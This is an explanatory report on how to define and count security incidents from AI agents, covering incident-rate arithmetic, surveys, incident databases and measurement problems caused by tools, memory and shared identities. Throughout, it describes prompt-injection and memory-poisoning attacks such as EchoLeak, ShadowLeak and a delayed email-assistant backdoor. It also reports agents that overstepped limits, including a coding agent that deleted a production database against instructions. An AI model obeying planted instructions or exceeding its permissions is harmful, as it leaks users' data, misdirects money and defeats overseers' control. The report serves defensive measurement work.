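# Measuring security incidents and harms from AI agents with tools, memory and identities

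## What an agent incident is and what an incident rate is made of

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. Research on the harm agents do is part of AI incident monitoring, which collects and classifies events in which AI systems injure people, cost them money or violate their rights. Most early data on harm from generative AI come from chat-based systems, which answer a user's messages but take no action outside the conversation. Agents can fail in ways that these systems cannot. A list of agent failures is hard to interpret because its length depends on how often agents fail, how many people use them, and how many failures people notice and report.

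### One task, done in a chat window and by an agent

A manager at a small firm wants to pay a plumber's invoice. With a chat-based system, she pastes in the invoice text, asks whether the total is right and reads the answer. Then she logs in to the bank and makes the transfer herself. If the system has garbled the account number, the error is only text on her screen until she acts on it.

With an agent, she types one sentence asking it to pay the plumber. The agent searches her mailbox, opens the attachment, looks up the supplier in the accounting software and orders the transfer, without anyone checking the account number. Each of these requests to outside software is a tool call. The agent makes them under an agent identity, which is the account, credentials and permissions it acts with. Here, they are the manager's own. The agent may also save the plumber's bank details for next month.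 Information that it stores and reads again in later sessions is its persistent memory. The run's trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses.

Now suppose the invoice is a forgery, with a line in white type telling any AI model to replace the supplier's saved bank details. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions planted in content it reads. If the agent writes the false details to its memory, the attack has become memory poisoning, and the agent will send the payment for next month's genuine invoice to the thief as well.

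Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, used input from 23 experts to work out what a security report about an agent should contain. They say agents differ from other AI systems mainly in their trajectory. An agent's failure unfolds over many steps, and the agent can directly change the computers and services around it, whereas an event with a conventional system may involve only one input and one output. They add that these differences are not strictly unique to agents, only much more pronounced in them.

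The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI". According to its *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, "agentic AI" generally refers to several co-ordinated agents that split up a task and work on it over long periods with little supervision. Pustozerova and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent. Under either usage, a system with several agents has a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which a task and its permissions passed, and one failure can leave traces at every link.

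### Incident, hazard, near miss, vulnerability

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote the OECD's definitions after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Their starting point is whether harm has happened. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

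- injury or damage to the health of a person or group, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the payment to the forger is an incident. It still counts if a criminal caused it, because the definition covers misuse. Perset and Aranda state that the definition also covers interactions between AI systems, including agentic ones.

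An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. If the bank's fraud check blocks the transfer, the event is a near miss because it could have caused harm but did not. The agent's standing permission to pay any account without approval is also a hazard under this definition, even on a day when nothing happens. The OECD's term therefore covers both countable events and conditions that can only be described. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) carries over the definitions of incident and hazard into a reporting scheme with 29 criteria.

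Near misses should have a separate name because other industries learn from them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses near-miss reporting as one of the design questions raised by nine case studies of safety-critical industries. But including near misses makes a count larger, so anyone comparing two data sources has to check whether each one includes them.

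*Good Practice Guidance on the Co-ordination of Digital Security Vulnerabilities* (Bernat, 2023) uses the definition of "vulnerability" from the OECD's 2022 recommendation, which is a technical weakness in a product or information system that someone can exploit to damage economic and social activities. The OECD's paper on AI incidents does not define the term. Some weaknesses are in a product's code, and others come from how an organisation runs its systems, mainly through misconfiguration or missing updates. The firm's decision to let its agent pay any account looks like a misconfiguration. The model's tendency to follow instructions in an attachment is harder to classify, because there may be no faulty line of code to patch. In both cases, the vulnerability is a property of the system, while an incident is an event, so one vulnerability may lead to many incidents or none.

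An incident rate means little until whoever computes it decides what counts as one incident. If one flaw misdirects 400 payments, that could be one incident or 400. Either count fits the OECD's phrase "series of events", and Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

### Safety incidents and security incidents

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. A safety incident is therefore one in which the system harms others, while a security incident is an attack on the system by an outsider. The OECD blog post *When it comes to AI incidents*, which gives its writers' views and not the organisation's, describes an example of each. In the safety incident, a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate,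 and an unrelated person received a fine. In the security incident, fraudulent prompts allegedly led an AI trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet.

The distinction affects what a report must contain and when it can be published. Investigators of a security incident need to know how the attacker got in and how many other people know the method. The OECD post explains that if few people know it, security practice favours keeping the weakness secret until the owners of affected systems have fixed it. This reason for delay does not apply when a camera misreads a shirt.

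Some definitions of a security incident don't require an attacker. Bernat and Crean, in the OECD's account of digital security policy, define a digital security incident as one that disrupts the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data, software, hardware or networks, and harms economic or social activity as a result. The cause may be an attack, human error or a power cut. By this definition, an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake has caused a security incident. A firm that reports "security incidents involving AI agents" may be counting only attacks, or it may be including accidents too.

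Some agent events are both security and safety incidents, even under the narrower definition. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which the developers' own agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. This was a security incident for the organisation whose systems the agents entered. It was a safety incident for the developer, because nobody had attacked the agents and the agents had wronged a third party. Separate databases of security and safety incidents could both record such an event, or both omit it because their maintainers expect the other to cover it.

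### Realized harm and demonstrated capability

Public lists of AI incidents often include events in which nobody was harmed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed agent-related events and records in a separate field whether harm was realized. It codes harm as realized only when a real party suffered a real consequence. A working attack that researchers run on a live product to show it is possible is coded as a demonstrated capability.

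In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit caused realized harm when it deleted a live production database despite instructions to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the user recovered the data by hand. A month earlier, researchers had shown that an attack named EchoLeak could use a crafted email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without anyone clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to any customer from EchoLeak.

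How an event comes to light does not determine whether it caused harm. Kumar and colleagues point out that a criminal's attempt in the wild may fail, while a controlled test on a live system may hurt a bystander. Demonstrations are good evidence that an attack can work, but they reveal almost nothing about how often it works on real users, because researchers choose their targets and publish their successes. A total that combines demonstrations with realized harms is not a measure of either one.

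### What a count is made of

Even a clean list of realized harms does not give a rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that every raw count mixes at least three things: how widely people use the systems, how often harm occurs per unit of use, and how likely people are to observe and report it. They borrow the reasoning from epidemiology, where the number of reported cases also depends on how many people met the pathogen and how many of the sick saw a doctor. They treat observing and reporting as one factor. For agents it helps to split them, since different people control each, and the result is an identity with four factors:

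recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate per unit of exposure × probability of detection × probability of disclosure

Exposure is the amount of use that could have produced an incident. Mengesha and colleagues define it as the opportunity for harm to occur, and they recommend setting it in advance with a question that names the subjects, the opportunity, the countable event and the period. In the invoice example, the question would be "Among invoices that firms hand to an agent with payment rights, how many end in a payment to the wrong account per year?" Counting exposure in users, tool calls or hours instead would give different rates.

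Most people who ask how dangerous agents are mean the incident rate. It is an average over many deployments, and it depends on the model, but also on the permissions and supervision people give agents and on how hard attackers try.

Detection means that someone notices the harm and connects it to the agent. The manager may learn of the misdirected payment only when the plumber calls. If the agent used her login, the bank's records will show the payment as hers, and the firm may blame her.

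Disclosure means that a detected event reaches whoever is counting. Its probability depends on the data source. It is close to one for a firm's internal log but may be very small for a public database built from news stories. Mengesha and colleagues note that such databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. Kumar and colleagues cite a public catalogue of data breaches whose maintainers warn that legal reporting requirements also skew its contents.

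This is an accounting identity that holds only on average. It requires a list with no duplicates or false entries, and it doesn't show variation within each factor. For instance, if large losses surface more often than small ones, the recorded cases will overstate the typical loss.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. They describe agents that pay invoices in two successive years.

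| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (invoices) | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Incident rate per million invoices | 100 | 50 |
| Incidents that occur | 200 | 200 |
| Probability of detection | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability of disclosure | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 |
| Recorded incidents per million invoices | 5 | 7.5 |

A newspaper that looks only at recorded incidents will report that they have tripled. A more careful analyst will divide by the number of invoices and conclude that the rate has risen by 50%. The actual number of incidents per invoice has halved, but the analyst's rate does not show this because detection and disclosure changed at the same time.

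Dividing one year by the other shows that the tripling came from detection and disclosure. Exposure doubled and the incident rate halved, so those two changes cancel. Detection grew by a factor of 1.2 and disclosure by 2.5, and 1.2 × 2.5 = 3. A trend is trustworthy if detection and disclosure stay constant, because they then drop out of the ratio and recorded incidents change by the same factor as real ones. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute values for this reason. That is a strong assumption for a technology that has only recently drawn the attention of journalists and security firms. Even in aviation, as Kumar and colleagues point out, NASA states that reports to its voluntary system cannot yield the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

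The size of the change can also depend on the unit of exposure. If the agents make 20 tool calls per invoice in year 1 and 40 in year 2, the true rate falls by three quarters per tool call, from 5 incidents per million calls to 1.25, but by only half per invoice. Both figures are correct. A firm deciding whether to let agents handle its invoices needs the rate per invoice, while an engineer comparing the reliability of single steps may prefer the rate per tool call.

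This leaves three questions about agents. What do counts from chat-based systems leave out when a system holds credentials and uses them to act? Which new data would let someone estimate exposure, detection and disclosure separately, instead of inferring a rate from a list of recorded cases? And how far can anyone extrapolate from today's figures while the models, their permissions and attackers' interest in them keep changing?

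## What has been measured about chat-based generative AI

Researchers have studied the harms of chat-based systems by surveying users about what they do and collecting news reports, and some developers have searched their own conversation logs. These methods inform different parts of the four-factor identity. Surveys can estimate exposure, and news databases record incidents. Conversation logs come closest to giving a rate, because a developer knows how many people use its product.

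### What users do

Prompt injections can reach a chatbot through a web page or an image, and they can do more damage if the chatbot has access to other programs. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) examines how often ordinary people use chatbots in ways that make such attacks possible. Earlier studies had described this behaviour but had not measured how common it was.

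In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults through Prolific, an online survey panel. The sample matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, except that it was 30 people short among Asian adults over 55. Of those screened, 1,166 (35.7%) used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of these completed the main questionnaire. The researchers removed 137 who failed a quality check, answered too fast or said they did not use chatbots after all. That left 906 regular users, with a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points. Many used chatbots both at work and in their leisure time, so the columns below overlap.

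| Behaviour | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded content they had not created | 236 (39.3%) | 266 (34.9%) |
| Gave the chatbot access to other programs | 142 (23.6%) | 119 (15.6%) |
| Did both | 72 (12.0%) | 63 (8.3%) |
| Never edited out sensitive details | 113 (18.8%) | 197 (25.8%) |

Doing both is the riskiest behaviour in the table because it gives an attacker the same opening as the forged invoice. The 72 people who did both at work correspond to about 3% of all UK adults in mid-2024.

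Even that figure may be too high. The questionnaire had separate questions about uploads and program access, and only 43 of the 906 respondents used a single chatbot, so a respondent's two answers could be about different chatbots. Someone who pastes web articles into ChatGPT and lets Copilot read her calendar is counted in the 12.0%, although instructions hidden in an article could not reach the calendar. "Content they had not created" is also broad, covering a colleague's memo as well as a stranger's PDF. The survey had no question about how often people uploaded such content, so the number of risky uploads cannot be calculated from it.

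Giving chatbots access to programs was significantly more common at work than in leisure time, while the difference in uploads could easily be due to chance. At work, 8.0% of users had connected a calendar and 6.3% their email. The only significant predictor of program access at work was whether the employer allowed chatbots, and the statistical model explained very little of the variation.

Grosse and Ebert also asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a request and whether the respondent had then tried to get the answer anyway. They call this jailbreaking, in a broad sense that requires no technical skill. Of the 906 respondents, 231 (25.5%) had tried it, about half of them more than once. They make up 27.7% of the 834 respondents whose answers about refusals appear in the results, and about two thirds of the 351 who had met a refusal. Their motives split almost evenly between testing the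 chatbot's limits, entertainment and wanting a particular piece of information. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene in it, and another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. A company that counts every attempt to get past a refusal as an attack would therefore include many people who meant no harm.

More than 92% of survey respondents who used chatbots at work said they never entered passwords, bank details or passport numbers. Of all respondents, 76.5% were unsure whether they could stop the chatbot's developer from training on what they typed.

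None of these figures measures incidents. Someone could upload strangers' documents every day for a year without being attacked, and the survey had no question about whether anyone had lost money or data. Grosse and Ebert warn that risky behaviour does not translate directly into actual risk. The answers are self-reported and may understate how often people share sensitive data, because a person who asks a chatbot for help with depression may not think of this as sharing health information. The survey also missed people who use a chatbot inside another product without realising it.

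The survey also predates the widespread use of agents. In 2024, most users did not take the extra step of connecting a chatbot to other programs, but an agent needs that access to work. An agent can also fetch outside content without the user uploading anything. The survey is a useful baseline for 2024, but its figures of 23.6% and 39.3% don't estimate how many users of agents face these risks today.

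### Databases built from news and submissions

The best-known general databases cover every kind of AI, including robotaxis and facial recognition, so chat-based systems account for only some of their entries. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from anyone. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so its entries include unproven claims. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some search for incidents systematically. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

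Human editors then decide whether a submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one, which makes a big difference to the count. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the database with 3,805 reports but only 815 incidents. Matching reports to incidents can be difficult because reports of the same incident may differ on basic facts. After a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, one headline put the number of injured workers at 24 and another at 55.

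The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) collects its entries automatically, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem to involve neither harm nor danger, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models also label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If one article describes an injury and two describe only a danger, the event is labelled a hazard. Another model then compares the event with the ten most similar entries to catch duplicates.

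The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage is likely to become a separate entry, so a lawsuit filed a year after an injury can add a second incident to the count. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

The *AI Incident Tracker* from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort the AIID's reports by type of risk, cause and severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The AIID's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the tool stores a short justification for each decision, which helps people trace its mistakes. Because the tracker relies entirely on the AIID's reports, finding the same trend in both is not independent confirmation.

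The databases' totals differ widely. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December 2026, AIM's combined total had reached about 19,565. The AIID's newest entries in mid-November were numbered up to 1828, but the true total may differ from these serial numbers. Both databases rely mainly on news reports, so much of the gap must come from how they select and group them.

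The hazards in AIM are also not mainly near misses. Of 17 entries dated 1 and 2 December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings or forecasts, such as Elon Musk's claim that AI could lead to human extinction. Only one, a series of cyberattacks on Greek ministries that defenders stopped, was a near miss in the ordinary sense. The sample is small, but it shows why AIM's combined total is not a count of things that went wrong.

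Mengesha and colleagues found similar problems when they searched both databases for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, AIM returned 77 matches, of which three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The AIID returned 12 matches, comprising six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite stories about many users. They also used software to estimate how many instances of harm each entry described. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two composite stories. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

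### Why fraud and deepfakes dominate

An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview* attributed 35% of all AIID incidents, and 57% of those reported in 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in this category, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The current version gives no percentages for these categories, but malicious actors are still the largest, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*.

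*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, followed by political influence operations, with 25. Only 11 concerned agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse. In a typical scam, criminals clone a relative's voice or show a celebrity endorsing an investment, and the victim sends them money. Each entry counts as one incident, but losses vary enormously. One entry concerns a $13,000 extortion call, and another concerns a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

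Atherton warns that the number of incidents in a group does not measure how often that harm occurs. After reading about manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, he searched local news for earlier cases, and 14 of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, judging by their titles. The additions also include old events that editors had only just processed. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of February 2026 reports that the database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. The increase from 108 to 148 therefore reflects the editors' work as well as events in the world.

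Fraud is also more likely to appear in a news database because it is easy to report. There is usually a victim, a sum of money and often a famous person's face. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and the event must fit its definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English could fail at almost every step. The databases show that AI-enabled fraud is real and varied, but they can't show that it is the most common harm from generative AI.

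Measuring incidents as a share of news coverage helps separate growing interest in AI from growing interest in its harms. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly groups AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. But the amount of AI news is a poor substitute for the amount of AI use, so neither figure measures the risk to a user.

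### Rates from conversation logs

Developers can see conversations that are never reported in the press. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at approximately 850 million in December 2025. If the rate was the same then, nearly 1.3 million people a week had such conversations.

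This rate measures apparent distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many may have already been in distress when they started the conversation and received a helpful answer. Detection errors can also distort the figure, as OpenAI acknowledges for rare events in general. For example, if a hypothetical classifier wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would make up two thirds of a reported rate of 0.15%.

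To estimate harm, Mengesha and colleagues also used OpenAI's published evaluations of the share of responses that OpenAI considered undesired in difficult conversations about self-harm. From these, they estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. They combined these shares with the 0.15% rate and estimates of how many people in the US used any major chatbot.

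US users had an estimated 4 million conversations with chatbots that showed signs of suicidal intent in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly fell from 60% to 33%, but the number rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million because use grew faster than the responses improved.

These estimates rest on strong assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's rate to other companies' chatbots and to all of 2024 and 2025. They also converted a figure for users into one for conversations, although one person may have several conversations in a week, and one conversation may last for several weeks. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the 60% probably overstates how often the chatbot gave a bad response in ordinary conversations. OpenAI measured the improvement by evaluating its own models. When Mengesha and colleagues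 ran simulations that allowed for rough uncertainty in their estimates, use grew while harm per conversation fell in 58.6% of them, and the trends were too weak to classify in another 31.6%.

Still, this is much closer to an incident rate than anything in the news databases. The event being counted and the denominator are explicit, so another researcher can replace a doubtful assumption and recalculate the result.

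### One person, one conversation

Chat-based systems are relatively easy to measure. Users and conversations are clear units, and developers know how many there are. Much of the evidence is in the text, where a person or a classifier can look for signs of danger or a harmful reply.

This convenience depends on harm happening in the way usually assumed, where one person has one conversation, reads the output and then acts on it. For example, a lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented, or a user in distress follows a chatbot's advice. Deepfake scams involve both a criminal who makes the video and a victim who watches it, but the victim still has to send the money.

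Harm is easier to prevent and detect when a person decides whether to act on a chatbot's output. A manager who pays a plumber herself may notice a wrong account number before paying, and if she misses it, she can reread the conversation to see why. An investigator would usually need only that conversation and her description of what she did next.

Even with chatbots, a single conversation or response can be too small a unit for measuring harm. Some of the people whose suicides made the news had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues note that models can get worse over long conversations. A study that grades individual responses could miss harm that builds up gradually. A weekly count of users cannot show whether the same people appear every week.

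Among these sources, only the databases, which include a few agent events, and the UK survey, which asked about program access, cover more than chat. The survey measured how many people had connected a chatbot to their email or calendar, but not what the chatbot did there.

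## How tools, memory and identities change what has to be counted

When a chatbot can act in someone's mailbox or calendar, its replies are no longer a complete record of what it did. Measures used for chat depend on the assumptions that a person reads each reply before anything happens, that one conversation contains both the cause and the harm, and that the account in the log belongs to whoever acted. All of these assumptions can be false for agents, sometimes in a single run.

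### Tools: harm without a reader

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. Software around the model keeps a list of messages, which begins with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model reads the list and produces the next step. If that step is a tool call, the software executes it, adds the result to the list and passes the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the run reaches its step limit. Depending on the settings, the user may see only the final reply.

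EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, exploited the fact that users don't see everything such a system does. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for the AI model. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the planted instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

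*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image or link. The firm Aim Security found the weakness in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it in June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

The chat-era method of grading replies fails here. OpenAI's graders could estimate how often ChatGPT responded badly to people in distress because the harm was in the words. A grader who read Copilot's answer as the employee saw it might have marked it correct and harmless. The raw text contained the image's address, so an automated check could in principle have caught the leak, but only if somebody had thought to look for it.

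In other cases the victim may have no trace of the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, which researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft could be missing from both the user's browser history and the employer's monitoring software. OpenAI fixed the weakness in early August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

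If a theft leaves victims no trace, only the provider can look for evidence of it, so a statement such as "no known exploitation" is only as reliable as the provider's search. Severity scores don't show how many people were attacked. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, but both scores measure how bad an attack could be.

### From the risk of one action to the risk of a run

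An agent may take hundreds of actions in response to one request, so a risk that looks negligible for each action can become substantial for the whole run. Let *p* be the chance that any one action is harmful and *k* the number of actions. One action is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. If the actions are independent, all *k* of them are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one harmful action is

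1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.0001, or one harmful action in 10,000, and *k* = 500, this gives 1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%. The result is 0.1% for a run of 10 actions and 39% for a run of 5,000. The claims that 99.99% of actions are safe and that one run in 20 goes wrong could therefore both be true of the same agent. To keep the risk of harm in a 500-action run below 1%, the developer would need to reduce *p* to about one in 50,000.

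In practice, the actions in a run depend on earlier ones. Because the software adds every tool result to the list that the model reads next, a misleading result or a planted instruction can influence all the later steps. If the agent opens the wrong customer's file at step 20, it may then edit, email and archive that customer's data. This dependence can also help, since an error message may lead the agent to correct a mistake.

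If *p* is the true average over all actions, a 500-action run contains 0.05 harmful actions on average. Every run that goes wrong contains at least one harmful action, so at most 5% of runs can go wrong, however the actions depend on each other. The 4.9% from the formula is therefore close to the maximum, and the actual share is lower when harmful actions cluster in the same runs.

Suppose one run in 100 meets a planted instruction, after which each of its 500 actions has a 1% chance of being harmful, while all other runs are safe. The average is still one harmful action in 10,000, but now only about 1% of runs contain any harmful actions, and those contain about five each. The formula would overstate the number of bad runs fivefold and would not show how bad they are. A test that presents the agent with single steps and no planted instruction would find a *p* of zero and so understate the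 number of bad runs.

Some failures have no *p* to measure. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) extracted 284 distinct attacks on agents from 98 sources. In some of these, the attacker leads the agent through steps that each look valid but together cause harm, so a reviewer who checked the steps one at a time would approve them all.

### Memory: harm that arrives later

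In the invoice example, the poisoned memory misdirects next month's payment. Truong-Le and colleagues found a similar delay in 31 of 34 published attacks on memory and on the document collections that agents search. These 31 attacks take effect only when the agent later retrieves the poisoned content. The figures cover attacks that researchers have described and don't measure how often users are affected.

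*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested a delayed attack on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email with hidden instructions, and the assistant stores them in its memory while reading the inbox for its user. Nothing else happens until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. An investigator with a separate log for each session would see roughly the following.

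| Session | What its log would contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | A request to read the inbox, the attacker's email and perhaps a write to memory | Any harm |
| Harmless sessions in between | Ordinary requests, perhaps with the poisoned entry among the retrieved memories | The attacker's email and any harm |
| Trigger | The user's question about tax, the retrieved entry and a call that sends an email to a stranger | The email from which the entry came |

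An investigator who followed the chat-era practice of examining the conversation in which the harm occurred would look at the last row, where the poisoned entry may look like one of the user's own preferences. Das and colleagues explain that the software inserts retrieved memories into the system prompt, the part of the input that models give the highest priority, rather than into the tool results. A log that marks only tool results as untrusted would therefore contain no warning in the session where the harm occurred. With some kinds of memory, users also can't inspect the stored entries.

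After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% against OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. Each figure is an average of 60 runs. The success rate did not fall steadily as the number of intervening sessions grew. But the results were unstable. When Das and colleagues shuffled the order of the harmless sessions in 20 repeated trials, the success rates for two of the four memory types had standard deviations of 43% and 33%.

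These percentages come from tests in which an automated search had refined the attack emails over as many as 40 rounds, the assistant always read them, and the user always raised the subject that triggered the attack. Turning 85% into an incident rate would require multiplying it by the chance that a real user receives such an email, the agent reads and stores it, and the user later discusses the subject that triggers the attack. Nobody has measured those chances. The incident rate would also depend on the deployment's defences. Those that Das and colleagues tried reduced the attack's success to between 0% and 5% in most configurations. The strictest defence blocked the assistant from sending any email in a session that had touched untrusted content, which also stopped it from answering ordinary mail.

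The standard laboratory measure, the attack success rate, counts only attacks that work in the session in which the agent encounters them, so an attack that only plants a memory counts as a failure. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) proposes two replacements, both of which exclude the session in which the memory is planted. "Behavioral reach" is the share of runs (whole sequences of sessions) in which the attacker's goal is achieved in at least one later session. "Task-level behavioral reach" is the share of all later sessions in which the goal is achieved.

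Behavioral reach and task-level reach can differ widely. In a hypothetical test of 10 runs, each with 20 sessions after the planting, the attack works once in one run, 15 times in another and never in the other eight. Behavioral reach is 2 out of 10 runs, or 20%, while task-level reach is 16 out of 200 sessions, or 8%. The first figure is useful for judging how many users an attacker can affect, and the second for judging how much of their work the attack spoils.

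Yang and colleagues applied these measures to 155 sequences of tasks and five memory systems. All five systems were vulnerable, to very different degrees, and tailoring the attack to the memory system increased its success by roughly 2% to 31%. Yang and colleagues also distinguish persistence, in which the original entry survives and the agent retrieves it again, from propagation, in which the agent copies the poisoned content into new or previously clean entries. Propagation complicates both clean-up and counting. If an administrator deletes the original entry and a copy causes harm a month later, the harm may look like the result of a new attack.

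In February, Microsoft (2026) published a count of real-world attempts to alter assistants' memory. Its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional instructions. The prompts came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses and not criminal groups. A typical link sits behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

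The figure of 50 counts different wordings. It doesn't measure how many people received the links, how many clicked, or how many assistants stored the instruction. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The count also comes from email, although most of the buttons were on websites. The count is good evidence that companies are trying to poison assistants' memories for commercial gain, but it doesn't show how often they succeed or whether anyone has lost money as a result.

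Delay also undermines any measure tied to a short period, such as OpenAI's weekly rate of conversations with signs of suicidal planning. If a memory poisoned in January causes a bad payment in March, the harm should be attributed to January's exposure but is counted in March. An analyst who counts January's harms at the end of that month will conclude that the month was safe. The search queries that Microsoft offers its customers cover a week by default and 30 days at most, so they would miss a link that someone clicked six weeks before the harm. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even this may be too short if an attacker builds up a compromise slowly.

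### Identity: whose name is in the log

Agents need credentials to do useful work. The open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues studied can hold their users' passwords for other services, as well as API keys, the secret codes that programs use to access a service. A bank's computer can check that a login is valid but usually can't detect whether a person or an agent is using it.

This rarely matters with chat, because the account belongs to the person who typed the messages. With an agent, the name in the log depends on how the firm has set up the agent's access. The table applies four possible arrangements to the plumber's invoice.

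| Arrangement | Name in the bank's log | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the manager's login | The manager | Whether she or the agent ordered the payment |
| Several agents share one key | The key | Which agent paid, and for whom |
| The agent has its own account | The agent | Who asked for the payment, and why |
| One agent delegates to another | The last agent in the chain | Who gave the original instruction, and where it changed |

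When the agent uses the manager's login, its mistakes move from the count of agent errors to the count of human errors. Suppose that in a year a firm's agents send 20 payments to the wrong account, its employees also send 20, and investigators blame employees for half of the agents' mistakes. The firm's records will then show 10 errors by agents and 30 by employees. Agents will appear three times as reliable as employees, although both made the same number of errors.

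When agents share a key, their actions usually aren't blamed on a person, but each agent's error rate can't be calculated. If five agents use the same key and one is faulty, the log contains a single stream of payments, with an error rate averaged across all five. Giving each agent its own key would fix this without changing anything else about the agents.

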